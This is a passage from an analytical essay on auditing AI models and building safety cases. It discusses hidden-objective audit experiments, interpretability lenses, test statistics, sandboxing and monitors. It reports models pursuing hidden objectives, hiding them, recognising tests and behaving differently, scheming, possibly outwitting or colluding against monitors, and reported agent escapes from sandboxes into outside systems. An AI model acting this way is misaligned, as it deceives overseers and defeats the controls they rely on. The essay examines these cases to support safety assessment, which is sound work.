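In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a fault that nobody had described to them. They gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting known biases in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The training data included accounts of a fictional study that listed these biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases it had only read about, such as by often adding a rhyme about the task to the end of a poem.

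Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, but that success relied heavily on access to samples of that data. The team without that access failed. Amodei says that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

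The exercise can't show how well those tools would have worked alone. The training data was also unusually informative, because it described the biases the model had learned to exploit. No document describes a fault that arises by accident, as one did in the models fine-tuned on insecure code.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model, this time knowing its objective. They found a feature for the reward models' biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they presented the same sentences without the dialogue format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The recommendation of chocolate, a deliberately planted fault, came partly from these features but mostly from separate pathways that the model had apparently learned during direct training on that bias.

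Testing tools on a single model gives little evidence about which ones help in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses each time. None of the tools gave it access to the training data.

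| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| The same approach, but the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The same approach, but the openings are the start of the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

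Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. On average, five tools that use a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. The tools made hardly any difference on models that had learned from demonstrations.

Part of the problem was the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored useful evidence, couldn't separate it from noise, or failed to turn it into a guess. A more capable agent or a trained person might do better with the same tools. Still, an assessor can't currently assume that looking inside a model will reveal more than thorough testing from outside.

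### Networks trained to be easier to read

Developers can also make later analysis easier by changing how they train the network. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to zero, leaving each unit with only a few connections. This could help with the tiny pedestrian network described earlier, whose weights for a human figure and for crossing stripes can be any pair that adds up to 6. If training had to set one of them to zero, the weights would be 6 and 0 or 0 and 6. In the second case, a reviewer would see at once that the network detects stripes and ignores people.

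*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares weight-sparse models with ordinary ones that predict text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, it looks for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that can do the task without the rest of the network. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models. In the reverse test, disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance. A circuit that passes both tests is a good candidate for the end point of a trace because it is both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

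*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger share than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model used for comparison. The zeros need no explanation, so a person could account for a large fraction of all the weights. This is the closest anyone has come to being able to tell an assessor what a particular weight does.

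The sparse models are easier to understand, but they keep only some of an ordinary model's skill with language, and researchers have mostly studied them on simple tasks. The 2025 paper also describes "bridges", which translate between the internal activity of a sparse model and that of an existing ordinary one. If these work well enough, researchers could study the sparse model to learn about the one that people use, but they would have to show that the two work alike.

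The decision to train a sparse network has a design rationale, unlike the individual weights. A team could record that it accepted a loss in performance so that reviewers could inspect the network, and an assessor could judge whether the loss was justified.

### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a slight change in the model's internal activity would affect the probability of every word it might produce, immediately or later, and average these effects over 1,000 prompts. They can then use the averages to translate the activity at any point into a ranked list of words that it generally makes more likely.

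The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence. They also asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Before it answered, they replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and the model named rugby. In repeated trials with different categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

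These patterns make up a small part of the activity. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full internal representation of each of many concepts into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for about 6–7% of the variation, yet swapping it alone succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for swapping the rest.

The lens is useful for auditing. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in reward models, it revealed the words "reward" and "bias". In a model prone to writing malicious code, it revealed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared, which suggests that the model had detected that the situation was artificial. When the researchers removed the patterns corresponding to those words, the model sometimes behaved badly in ways it otherwise hadn't. This matters to assessors who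 rely on tests, because a model that behaves well only in obvious tests may not behave well in service.

But the lens can miss information that a model is using. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a sentence that called for an adjective. It supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked the model to name the part of speech. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model still produces fluent text and draws many simple inferences when they suppress everything the lens can read. A dangerous behavior that needs no deliberate reasoning could therefore go unnoticed. The basic technique can also only detect concepts that fit in a single token.

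### How far an assessor can rely on an explanation

More than one explanation may fit the same behaviour. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers changed the training settings for modular addition and got networks with qualitatively different mechanisms. An explanation of one network therefore may not apply to a retrained version, even if both pass the same tests. The paper argues that the different networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. That may well be true, but an assessor worried about a particular fault may need details that the abstraction leaves out.

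Researchers can also disagree about a single kind of calculation. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the sum's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how language models represent numbers and described addition as rotation around circles, much as in the modular network. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely agree, but some of the features they found don't fit the circles. Interventions can rule out some explanations, as in the Dallas example, but two explanations that have passed every test so far could still give different predictions for an untried input.

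Explanations of large models are also partial. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, observed that nobody had shown interpretability methods to be complete enough for traceability, and that designers mainly used them to improve networks rather than to support a safety assessment. The tools have improved greatly since then, but Anthropic's own figures suggest the objection still holds for large language models.

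A partial explanation can still be useful. An engineer who finds one bad line in a million lines of old code has found a real fault, and a feature for pleasing reward models is a real finding too. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret in a network than in old code, where the engineer at least knows which lines nobody has read. Error nodes indicate how much of a network's calculation is missing from a graph, but not whether the missing part matters.

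Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the available tools would find it a quarter of the time. If the tools find nothing, the chance falls only to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.9), or 7.7%. If they would find it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues write that a failure to find problems with their own method would probably provide only "a very modest update" in a safety case.

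Collections like AuditBench can be used to measure how often tools succeed, which an assessor needs to know before giving weight to a clean result. But planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the measured rate may not apply outside the collection. In 2025, Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Even if the company succeeds, an assessor will want to know which problems interpretability still can't reliably detect.

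### Can a recovered mechanism serve as a rationale?

Even if researchers explained a network completely, it would still be unclear whether they had found its design rationale or only described how it works. Parnas and Clements provide the best case for calling such an explanation a rationale, since they accepted design documents that engineers tidy up afterwards. By that standard, it shouldn't matter that training found the mechanism by trial and error. An engineer could write a design document for the trained modular-addition network and check each line of it.

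| Design element | Part of the network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Represent each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies | Input weights | Only six frequencies are noticeably present, and later parts use five of them |
| Calculate the sine and cosine of the sum | Middle layer | Formulas can replace 433 of the 512 units without loss of accuracy |
| Score each answer by cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), added over the frequencies | Output weights | Ten patterns leave a remainder of under 0.55% |

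This document has many of the benefits of a conventional design. An assessor can follow the mathematics to see why the method gives the right answer. The assessor can also work backwards and question the 79 units that don't closely follow a formula, just as they would question code that traces to no requirement. The document also contains something like a reason for using several frequencies, since one alone would leave too small a margin between right and wrong answers.

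Reconstructing the network's workings can't reveal a reason for choosing the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, because no one compared them with others and preferred them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such frequencies emerge from random starting weights through what it calls a lottery ticket mechanism. This causal explanation belongs with the provenance record. Researchers could now make the comparison by training networks with different frequencies and measuring the margins. If they then decided to keep the original five, they would have a reason for keeping the design, but it would not be the reason the design came about.

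It hardly matters to an assessor when somebody made the comparison, provided they made it properly. A missing statement of the intended limits of use is more serious. A complete analysis of the tiny pedestrian network would reveal that it fails when there are no crossing stripes, but not whether the developers meant the car to drive only where pedestrians use crossings or hadn't thought of pedestrians who cross elsewhere. Similarly, nothing in the braking software's code shows whether the team had a slow delivery van in mind.

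A mechanism also looks the same whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers can explain, step by step, why the model in the auditing exercise adds rhymes to poems, just as well as they could explain a behaviour its developers intended. They can identify the rhymes as an unintended function only by comparing them with a requirement. Parnas and Clements could assume that the people writing the tidy document knew the requirements and could change the program wherever it differed from the document. An interpretability researcher usually has to hope that the document matches the network, because nobody can edit the network line by line.

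Knowledge of a mechanism can still give developers reasons for their next decision. Gurnee and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a model's unspoken reasoning relies on representations of words it might say later. They therefore trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations measurably improved, although they hadn't trained it on that behaviour. Removing the new internal patterns largely reversed the improvement. A developer using this method could record before training which mechanism the training is meant to change, why that should help, and what result would show that the reasoning was wrong.

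## Safety cases for general-purpose models without a trace into the weights

A company that uses a language model to sort letters can state the whole task and test the model on past letters. A developer that offers the same model to the public has to argue that it is safe without knowing what people will ask it to do. Interpretability can supply some of the evidence, but not yet enough to establish how a large model will behave in situations nobody has tried.

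### Requirements for a system with no fixed function

Unlike the braking requirements, many of the most serious requirements for a general-purpose model describe what it must not do, such as help someone make a chemical weapon. A tester can support the claim that a car meets a braking requirement by showing that it brakes at various distances, but a prohibition on a model covers everything anyone might type, and a single bad answer shows that the model fails it. Developers also have to preserve useful behaviour that is close to what is forbidden, since a model that could do nothing would meet every prohibition. For example, explaining which household cleaners are dangerous to mix protects most people who ask, but could help a few who want to do harm.

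Tracing backwards is also much less useful for a general-purpose model. In the braking program, a line that traced to no requirement was suspicious for that reason alone. Most of a general-purpose model's behaviour has no specific requirement behind it, including behaviour its developer welcomes, such as writing a limerick about tax law. Engineers therefore can't find the dangerous behaviour by looking for whatever lacks a requirement.

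A description of intended use does not limit the tests for a general-purpose model either. SMIRK's developers could restrict their system to a rural road on a clear day, and EASA asks for similar limits on networks in aircraft. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover after training what a general-purpose model can do, instead of defining it beforehand. Companies that build products on someone else's model also risk having a safety case for a version that is no longer in use, because the model's developer may update it without notice.

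Even the main claim of the safety case is open to dispute. An early proposal by Joshua Clymer and colleagues focused on catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only once it could do that much harm, and who should decide. A claim limited to catastrophes might not cover a sycophantic model that did slight harm to millions of people.

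People who work on these safety cases disagree about what could replace the missing trace. Some think nothing can until researchers understand the model's mechanisms. Others would rely on records of training decisions, tests of the model's behaviour, or conventional software around the model.

### Whether a safety case needs an explanation of the mechanism

Collman, Rogero and Brewer take the most sceptical view, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the essay, but they wrote it in their own names. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them.

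Collman and colleagues object that these companies listed the dangers they could foresee without estimating the total risk. A list can't establish an upper limit on the total risk if its writers don't understand the system well enough to know what is missing. Suppose a developer lists ten dangers and reduces the chance of catastrophe from each to 0.01%, or about 0.1% in all. If unlisted dangers add another 2%, the total is about 2.1%, and reducing the listed dangers further will hardly change it.

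In its framework, for example, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had left no substantial threat unevaluated. But it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments, saying it didn't yet understand that ability well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that developers should report a wide range of possible risk when they understand a danger poorly, because leaving it out conceals it. They compare AI with nuclear power, where operators need a deep understanding of a plant's mechanisms and enough redundant safeguards to recover from several unprecedented failures. They want AI developers to publish estimates of the total risk, even if these are partly guesses, and either stop or openly justify continuing.

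Mature industries don't always produce such a number. Aviation regulators approve level A software without one, but they rely on engineers being able to read the design and code, so on balance this example supports the demand for understanding.

A better reply to the sceptics is that how much an assessor needs to understand about a model depends on the claim. If the worst a model can do is misdirect a letter, nobody has to explain its weights. An assessor might also accept that a small model can't plan a serious cyberattack if it fails at much easier steps. The sceptics' argument is strongest for very capable models that could do severe harm, where a safety case needs high confidence and the dangers are hardest to list. For these models, the argument gives good reason to reject a case built only on a list of dangers and passed tests. It doesn't show that a complete mechanistic explanation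 is the only remedy, and most of the essay is about unquantified risk rather than mechanisms.

### Letting training decisions carry the case

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, make the best argument for relying on the developer's decisions. Most safety cases for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers instead consider an aircraft safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step in their argument.

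An AI developer would therefore start the safety case before training. For each hazard, it would try first to remove the hazard and then to reduce its probability or severity. Somebody with the authority to do so would have to accept the risk that remained. Feakins and colleagues illustrate this with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. A model can help with such weapons partly because its pretraining data contains relevant information. The data is too large for the developer to remove all of it.
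2. The developer trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but this method is imperfect.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, the training method in which a model reasons about written rules, to deal with harmful requests that still succeed.
4. Human feedback can make the model more sycophantic, so the person responsible for the risk decides whether to accept this side effect.

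This is a design rationale for the training process. It records why each measure was not enough by itself, so somebody who later wanted to drop deliberative alignment could see which weakness it was meant to cover. The rationale and a behaviour specification, which supplies the requirements, would together give an assessor much more to question than a list of test scores.

The comparison with aircraft fails at the step where a decision is supposed to affect the model. An engineer can calculate roughly how well a thicker blade will withstand a bird strike before anyone makes it, but no comparable calculation predicts what deliberative alignment will do to a model's weights. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which the method reduced scheming (secretly pursuing aims the developers don't share) from over 10% to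 under 1%. Those percentages come from tests of behaviour, so the argument from training decisions still depends on testing at this step. A rate just under 1% would also allow almost 100 cases of scheming in 10,000 similar situations.

The records may also be wrong. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. If the automated graders that score answers during reinforcement learning can read the chain of thought, training may teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning. OpenAI recommends hiding it from graders, but has disclosed that graders had access to it in some of the training of its recent models. A safety case that cited the recommendation would have been mistaken about those training runs. To find such an error, an assessor needs logs of what each grader received as well as the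 reasons for the recommendation.

### What testing can establish by itself

People who would base a safety case on behaviour point out that a model harms someone only through what it does. Tests measure that behaviour directly, including effects that a reader of the training records would not have predicted, such as the bad advice from models fine-tuned on insecure code. NASA accepted its evolved antenna largely because of such tests, though under conditions that a general-purpose model doesn't meet.

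A related argument is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for applying safety cases to these models, included such inability arguments. If skilled testers make every reasonable effort to get a model to plan a cyberattack and it can't, an assessor doesn't need to know which weights are responsible. However, the testers may have missed the right approach. Collman and colleagues describe test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later users may find better prompts or fine-tune the model. A highly capable model might also deliberately do badly on the tests.

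Statistics impose a limit even if none of this happens. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, testers set this equal to 0.05:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 3,000 trials and no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If they see a single failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. The 596 prompts that Guo and Wolfe wrote for OpenAI's Model Spec aren't a random sample of real use, but even if they were, a perfect score would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5%.

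To support a limit of one in a billion, testers would need three billion trials without a failure. A computer might generate that many short answers, but a person or program would also have to judge them. If a person needed a minute for each, judging them all would take about 30,000 people a year. If an automatic judge missed one failure in ten, the limit would rise from 3/*n* to about 3.3/*n*. If it consistently missed a particular kind of failure, the tests would give no assurance about that kind.

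In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, showed that testing conventional software for any practical length of time could not demonstrate the reliability expected of the most critical systems. In a calculation associated with this work, an assessor has no evidence besides the tests and initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the next *n* will also go without one is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. Even after a million successes, the chance of another million is therefore only about even. To be more confident, the assessor needs some other reason to expect a low failure rate, which in conventional engineering comes partly from the design.

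The trials must also resemble actual use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, employees saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. A model that keeps working for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted. If each action has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, a task with 5,000 actions has almost a 5% chance of including a harmful one. OpenAI used the failures to write new tests and improve its monitoring before restoring limited access. This was a sensible response, but it applies only to failures somebody has already seen.

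Some users also look for failures on purpose. If one wording in a million gets a forbidden answer, an ordinary user will probably never find it. A program that tries a million independently chosen wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one. A low average failure rate in normal use therefore gives little protection against attackers.

Unlike the antenna, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Gurnee and colleagues found when they suppressed Claude's internal patterns for words such as "fake". If a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining 10% provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the limit is 30/*n* instead of 3/*n*. If it recognises every test, the tests can't show how it will behave in service, however many it passes. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or use recordings of real work,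 but they also have to estimate how often the model still recognises a test.

Testing can still support a modest claim. If a company can tolerate one misdirected letter in 100, about 300 independent letters without an error are enough to support that limit, provided future letters are like past ones. Such evidence falls far short of showing that a public chatbot will never help with a terrorist attack.

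### Giving requirements to the software around the model

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by assigning a requirement to something other than the model. Suppose a company lets a model read its email and pay its invoices, but requires a person to approve any payment that would take a supplier above 1,000 euros in a week. The company could instruct the model to follow this rule, but compliance would then depend on the weights. It could instead program the payment service to reject any payment that breaks the rule. Engineers can trace that rule from hazard to code to test, and measure structural coverage, without knowing anything about the model.

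| Requirement | Where engineers put it | What they can trace conventionally |
|---|---|---|
| No supplier receives over 1,000 euros a week without approval | Payment service | The whole requirement |
| Company data goes only to approved addresses | Network filter | The whole requirement |
| The assistant stops within a minute of a stop command | Shutdown control | The whole requirement |
| Somebody receives an alert if the assistant tries to get around a restriction | Monitor that contains trained models | Delivery of the alert, but not detection of the attempt |
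| The assistant doesn't mislead the person who approves payments | The model itself | Nothing inside the model |

This is the safety cage proposed for camera networks, applied to a model that can act in many more ways. It is useful because a safety case covers a whole system, and engineers can often make a system safe in some respect without making every part trustworthy. They still need to get the details right. If the limit applied to each payment instead of each week's total, the model could get around it by splitting a 1,200-euro invoice into two payments of 600.

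According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company can't yet fully rely on its models' alignment (their tendency to act as intended), so during training it relies heavily on restricting what they can reach. It runs models in sandboxes (isolated environments with limited permissions) and in virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer. It also cuts the entire training cluster off from the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay available even when no task needs them.

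A case of this kind still assumes that the model can't defeat the controls, or won't try. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Sandboxes and DNS are conventional technology, and engineers can trace requirements to them. But a filter that is adequate for one model may fail when a more capable one searches it for mistakes. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out, but this is another behavioural test and has the usual limits.

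Relying on the monitors requires a similar assumption, because they are partly neural networks. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes first check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record of its actions. Tracing a requirement to detect escape attempts therefore leads from the monitored model's weights to the weights of the monitors.

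A monitor can still reduce the risk. If a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000 and the monitor catches 99% of the attempts, an attempt gets past the monitor in about one task in a million. This estimate assumes that the monitor catches the model's real attempts as often as it catches the attempts in its tests. If the model chooses only actions that the monitor misses, the rate stays at one in 10,000. Collman and colleagues raise this problem for any monitor of a highly capable model, because the model might outwit a weaker monitor or collude with a copy of itself.

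OpenAI has published some evidence that its monitors work. In a replay of the records from the Hugging Face incident, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI had strengthened the monitors in response to that incident, so it was likely that they would catch it. The September escape was a better test because it was new. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

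OpenAI replayed a small set of the long-running model's earlier failures and found that its safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity.

Engineers can trace what happens after detection much more easily. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家, 2026) describes a stop control that halts further output from research models within 35 seconds. OpenAI built it into the shared infrastructure, so research teams don't each have to provide their own. Assessors can test these times in a drill, but they also have to compare them with how quickly the harm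 would happen. An hour would have been enough to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would be much too long if a model were deleting a hospital's records.

Controls of this kind become less effective as a model becomes more useful. OpenAI's employees need models that can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, and OpenAI accepts that it must rely more on alignment as a result. Permissions offer little protection for a chatbot that only talks, because its bad advice can do harm even if it can't make payments or connect to anything beyond the chat. A filter might block the advice, but a filter that judges meaning is usually a trained model as well.

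### Where published safety cases reach the model

Published proposals generally combine several of these approaches. Tracing each approach to its claims about the model shows what kind of evidence those claims need.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues published the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument in 2025. It starts from the whole system in its setting and considers safety together with ethical concerns such as fairness. It shares several authors with AMLAS, which can provide the part of the argument about a component trained for one task. However, AMLAS starts from measurable requirements, which a general-purpose model lacks.

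Lee and colleagues provide templates that developers can fill in and combine, and try them on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. They conclude that arguments relying on deterministic traceability can't fully apply to general-purpose models. Their method still traces each risk to the measure that controls it and then to test results, without tracing anything into the weights.

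Often there is no correct answer to test against, and the templates then allow a developer to argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. If two officials agree on the best bid in 80% of cases, and the AI system agrees with each of them equally often, that is useful evidence that its judgement is comparable to theirs. But the argument depends on the quality of the baseline, so it wouldn't reveal a bias towards large firms if both officials had the same bias.

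| Proposal | Claim at which the argument reaches the model | Evidence for that claim |
|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues, inability argument | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Tests in which people try to bring the ability out |
| BIG argument | The trained component is safe enough for its role in the system | Data records and independent tests for a narrow component, but mainly tests of abilities and behaviour for a general one |
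| Feakins and colleagues, worked case | Development and later controls reduce deceptive behaviour and help with weapons | Published results on data filtering, training methods, tests and safeguards |
| Lee and colleagues, comparative argument | The model does no worse than a baseline | Comparisons with people or existing systems, and expert judgement |
| OpenAI's guidelines for training | Training doesn't encourage misaligned actions, and monitors would notice them | Reviews of training data, records of agents' activity, and monitoring |

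The worked case by Feakins and colleagues demonstrates a method and doesn't concern an actual model. Its main claim is that a frontier system won't have a catastrophic impact, which they support by considering deceptive behaviour and weapons separately. For each, it covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from research on various models, so a developer would have to replace it with results for its own model. Some elements of the diagram are explicitly unfinished.

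Feakins and colleagues are also right to insist on an argument linking a claim to its evidence. They criticise a template for inability arguments in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. A test result alone can't support so broad a claim. Somebody has to argue that the test tasks represent what attackers would attempt, that the testers tried hard enough, and that the result will still apply when users give the model new tools.

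OpenAI's guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new complexity emerges at each level of capability and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover a model's later use inside or outside the company.

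Many of the measures concern what training rewards. Under the guidelines, developers should check training tasks with AI agents and by hand, and penalise models that exploit flaws in them. Checking a sample has the same statistical limit as any other test. If reviewers examine 1,000 random tasks out of 100,000 and find none that a model could cheat on, up to about 300 such tasks could plausibly remain. Developers should also measure how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, which at least makes explicit an assumption behind the behavioural evidence.

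Other measures resemble conventional records. Developers should store transcripts of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, with the power to veto the training run, and that those responsible for the run should be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring another model's answers. This would be a useful trace, but it would link one model to the next rather than a requirement to the weights.

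By November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It also signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose first assessments are meant to complement them. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

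- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Training data and records of changes to the training bear on the claim about incentives, while test results and monitoring logs bear on the claims about behaviour. The claim about detectable reasoning supports the others. If a model could plan something without leaving signs in its reasoning or actions, a clean monitoring log would be much weaker evidence. Clean test results would be too, because the model might have recognised the tests without saying so.

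Apollo plans to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions, so readers should at least be able to tell which of the four claims they have to take on trust.
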